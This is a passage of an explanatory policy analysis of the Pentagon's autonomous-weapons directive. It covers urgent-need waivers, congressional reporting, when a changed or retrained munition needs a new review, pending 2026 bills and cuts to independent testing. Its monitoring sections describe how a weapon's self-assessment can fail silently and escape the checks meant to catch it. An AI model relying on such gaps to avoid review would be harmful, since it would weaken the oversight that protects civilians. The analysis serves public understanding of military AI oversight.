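Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. If the army fielded the munition as a semi-autonomous weapon for attacking columns that an operator has selected, a brigade would need specific approval to send it to attack any armored vehicle in a set area. This rule is hard to enforce because the two uses may differ only in the operator's instruction. CSIS proposes a definition that also covers software that directs other weapons. If the Pentagon adopted it, a program that selected targets and launched munitions at them without an operator could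 need senior approval too.

### Waivers and notices to Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver removes the approvals and the checklist but leaves the stop-or-ask clause and the general duty to test in place. However, the directive's testing section sets no deadline, and the requirement that officials look at test results before fielding comes from the checklist. After a waiver, the army could arguably send the munition to a brigade first and finish the tests later, unless other purchasing rules prevented it.

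Human Rights Watch considers the waiver a significant loophole. A commander facing an invasion could reply that people also die while the military waits for signatures, but this argument is weaker if the review is as simple as Horowitz describes, because officials can read a short checklist quickly. Most of the delay would come from producing the test results, which officials most need to see when the weapon would be used over a town.

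Congress has added three reporting duties through the yearly defense authorization acts, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe:

- Under the 2024 act, the Pentagon has to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why.
- Under the 2025 act, it has to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver.
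- Under the 2026 act, it has to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

The waiver notice has to be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and the law requires it to go to the committees rather than to the public. The Pentagon could currently tell Congress that a waiver will last six months and leave it in place for years. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress could require an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. The notice also doesn't have to cover how the weapon behaves in unfamiliar scenes, although a committee could ask about this.

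### An approval for particular conditions

Approval under the directive has no expiry date, but it covers only what the officials reviewed. A modified version of the weapon needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if one of these changes is substantial enough to take it outside the earlier approval:

- its algorithms;
- its intended missions;
- the environments in which the military intends to use it;
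- its intended targets;
- the countermeasures that the military expects from an enemy.

Suppose the officials approved the munition for open country from April to October. If the army builds a winter version for use over snow, that version needs its own review because the intended environment has changed. The case is less clear if the army launches the unmodified munition in January. The rule on new reviews covers modified versions, so nobody would have to reopen the approval. But the launch would break a different rule, which requires commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval.

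An enemy can also make an approval out of date. If the enemy starts parking tanks among harvesters, the munition will make more mistakes even though nobody has modified it. Its approval probably stands until the army changes the software in response.

Monitoring is supposed to catch such changes. Before fielding, the officials verify that the service will watch for shifts in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and the way troops use it, and will deal with any that could make it fail. The munition's deferrals can help reveal these shifts. If it normally defers in 5 percent of scenes and a brigade records 200 scenes a week, the brigade should expect about 10 deferrals a week. If the scenes are independent, the number will usually fall between 4 and 16. Thirty in one week would strongly suggest that the weather, the cameras or the enemy's behavior had changed.

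However, the count of deferrals includes only objects that the detector flags as unfamiliar. If it classifies harvesters as familiar, deferrals will stay near 10 a week while the munition destroys farm machinery. The brigade therefore needs a separate source of information, such as a reconnaissance drone that films a sample of the strikes.

The directive doesn't specify what should follow a bad result. The service must address the change and do any further testing the change requires, but it has no explicit duty to stop using the weapon in the meantime or to tell the officials who approved it. Those officials could try to fill the gap by attaching conditions to their approval. For example, they might approve the munition only while its weekly deferrals stay below 20, and require a new review if they don't.

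### Retraining after approval

The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, the officials verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Speed matters because the whole fleet shares any fault in the software, and the army will want a fix within days.

Retraining moves the competence boundary. Suppose the approved version deferred on 70 of 100 mistakes in snow and on 20 of 100 mistakes with farm machinery. The developers add pictures of machinery and retrain. The new version rarely mistakes a harvester for a tank, but it defers on only 45 of 100 mistakes in snow, because the network's internal features have shifted while the detector's threshold has stayed the same. The test results that supported the approval therefore no longer describe how the munition behaves.

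This update probably would not need a new senior review. The algorithm is different, but the mission, environment and targets are the same, so the program office could reasonably argue that the original approval covers it. The Pentagon has a practical reason to agree. If every retraining counted as a substantial change, the officials would have to review each one twice, and nobody could correct a fault within days.

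The main protection is therefore retesting. Any changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that "critical safety features" have not become worse. The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state. But the directive defines operating states as variables that reflect the system's status, so a retrained network may have the same ones as before. The directive doesn't define critical safety features. A program office would have to check the novelty detector after every update if it had listed the detector as a critical safety feature from the start, but might not if it had listed only the fuse and the self-destruct mechanism.

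A computer can test a new version on thousands of sealed pictures in a few hours. Keeping up the supply of unfamiliar scenes is harder, because each fix uses some of them up and the independent team has to find replacements. Live flights and full operator shifts take much longer, so the army could not repeat them for every update.

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that its makers keep retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The Pentagon officials could approve the munition together with a similar plan. The developers could then release an update within the approved envelope once it passed a fresh sealed test at the original pass mark,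 but a version for snow would need a new review. The plan would work only if the independent team could write new test scenes as fast as the developers retrained the software.

### What the 2026 bills would change

Bills before Congress would make approvals expire, though none has become law. Under RAIDA, a Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, an approval would be valid for three years. Weapons exempt under the directive would also need a review unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied, and those exceptions don't include semi-autonomous weapons as a group. The review would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops or fields, so it would probably include the munition's recognition software even when an operator selects the targets.

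Three years is a long approval period for learned software, since developers who retrained the munition every month could produce 36 versions before the approval expired. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, and that provision doesn't list which kinds of change would make a variant different. A fixed expiry date would still force someone to review an unmodified weapon after the war had changed. The directive doesn't clearly require that review.

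RAIDA is looser than the directive in other ways. The under secretary for research and engineering alone would approve weapons, and would have to consult the vice chairman only before fielding. The under secretary could also temporarily waive the updated legal review for a weapon deployed in a conflict. The text allows this "for longer than one year", which may be an error for "no longer than one year".

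One of the bill's exceptions could remove the renewal requirement for unsupervised munitions, which rely most heavily on their own self-assessment. It covers a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the secretary of defense has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify the defense committees, and any of them can object within 30 days. Read literally, the exception would free a weapon that met these conditions from the bill's testing duties and its review rules, including the three-year limit. The directive, by contrast, requires testing even for exempt weapons. Under the exception, the bill would not require anyone to check the weapon's self-assessment again, although the directive still could.

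The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would add a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. These records could show how often weapons treat unfamiliar scenes as familiar in real use, which no staged test can establish. But they would include only the cases that somebody noticed, and a munition that hits a harvester out of view of any camera would go unreported. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't directly address the urgent-need waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The House committee's draft would instead give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

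### The test office's budget

The Senate draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office to reduce its staff by about half. Congress can reject the proposed cut, but the request indicates that the department wants to pay for less independent testing.

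The office matters especially after a weapon has passed its review. Under the directive, it sets standards for collecting data on fielded weapons and decides which new or revised operating states need more testing. It also approves the operational test plans for major programs and for others it chooses to oversee. With less money, it would probably have to choose fewer of these other programs, and a cheap munition that the army buys by the thousand could easily be left out. The army would still have to test the munition, but the office would not check its plan.

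### Faster approvals for drones and counter-drone weapons

Other orders from 2026 push for speed. In a January strategy memorandum quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth asserted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a June 29 memorandum issued under the department's secondary name, put one manager in charge of most new drone programs. The manager sets safety certification standards, decides when systems are ready for mass production, oversees operational tests and can halt fielding.

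The advantage of giving one person all these powers is that somebody clearly has the authority to stop a munition that fails its tests. But the same manager is responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly, and the memorandum calls speed of execution "paramount". The memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09. The under secretary for policy, who takes part in both approvals, remains the lead on policy but has to coordinate with the manager on anything involving unmanned systems. The senior review therefore appears to remain in force.

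Hegseth's September 28 memorandum on counter-drone weapons aims to speed up safety reviews and the approval of radio frequencies and software. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk, and that approval for tested software to run on military networks should take days or weeks instead of months. A corrected version dated November 5 also requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction removed a line about how lawyers would help coordinate "a fielding review".

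Neither article mentions the directive or the senior review, and it is unclear whether the deleted line referred to that review. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from the review anyway, because they defend bases against materiel targets with an operator supervising. The memoranda could still affect the ordinary safety checks that exempt weapons depend on. If a reviewer holds back an interceptor to find out whether it mistakes light aircraft for drones, the delay will be recorded as a risk. Vincent's accounts don't mention a similar record for approvals that came too early.

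The memorandum of November 30 on the Autonomous Warfare Command, the planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts, doesn't appear to affect the review either. Vincent reports that the command's organizers plan to consult Congress by December 31 on purchasing powers and other "service-like authorities", and that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The directive already applies to combatant commands, so weapons that the new command bought would still need senior approval. But the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies have the duties to design weapons, test them and submit them for review. If the new command is to develop its own weapons, the ordered update of the directive would have to add it to that list.

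### Reviews so far

Almost nothing is public about how the review has worked in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the review was created, that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Every autonomous weapon in service may have been exempt or older than the directive. Developers may also have avoided such weapons, since Horowitz writes that many people inside the department wrongly believed the directive prohibited them.

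After the 2023 revision, the Defense Department withheld details of its weapon reviews. That August, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," but said the details were classified. A spokesperson later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

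Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that the munition mistakes harvesters for tanks would exploit that mistake. Secrecy is harder to justify about the number of reviews, or about whether the officials routinely ask for evidence of how a weapon behaves in unfamiliar scenes, because the Pentagon could publish both without describing any weapon.
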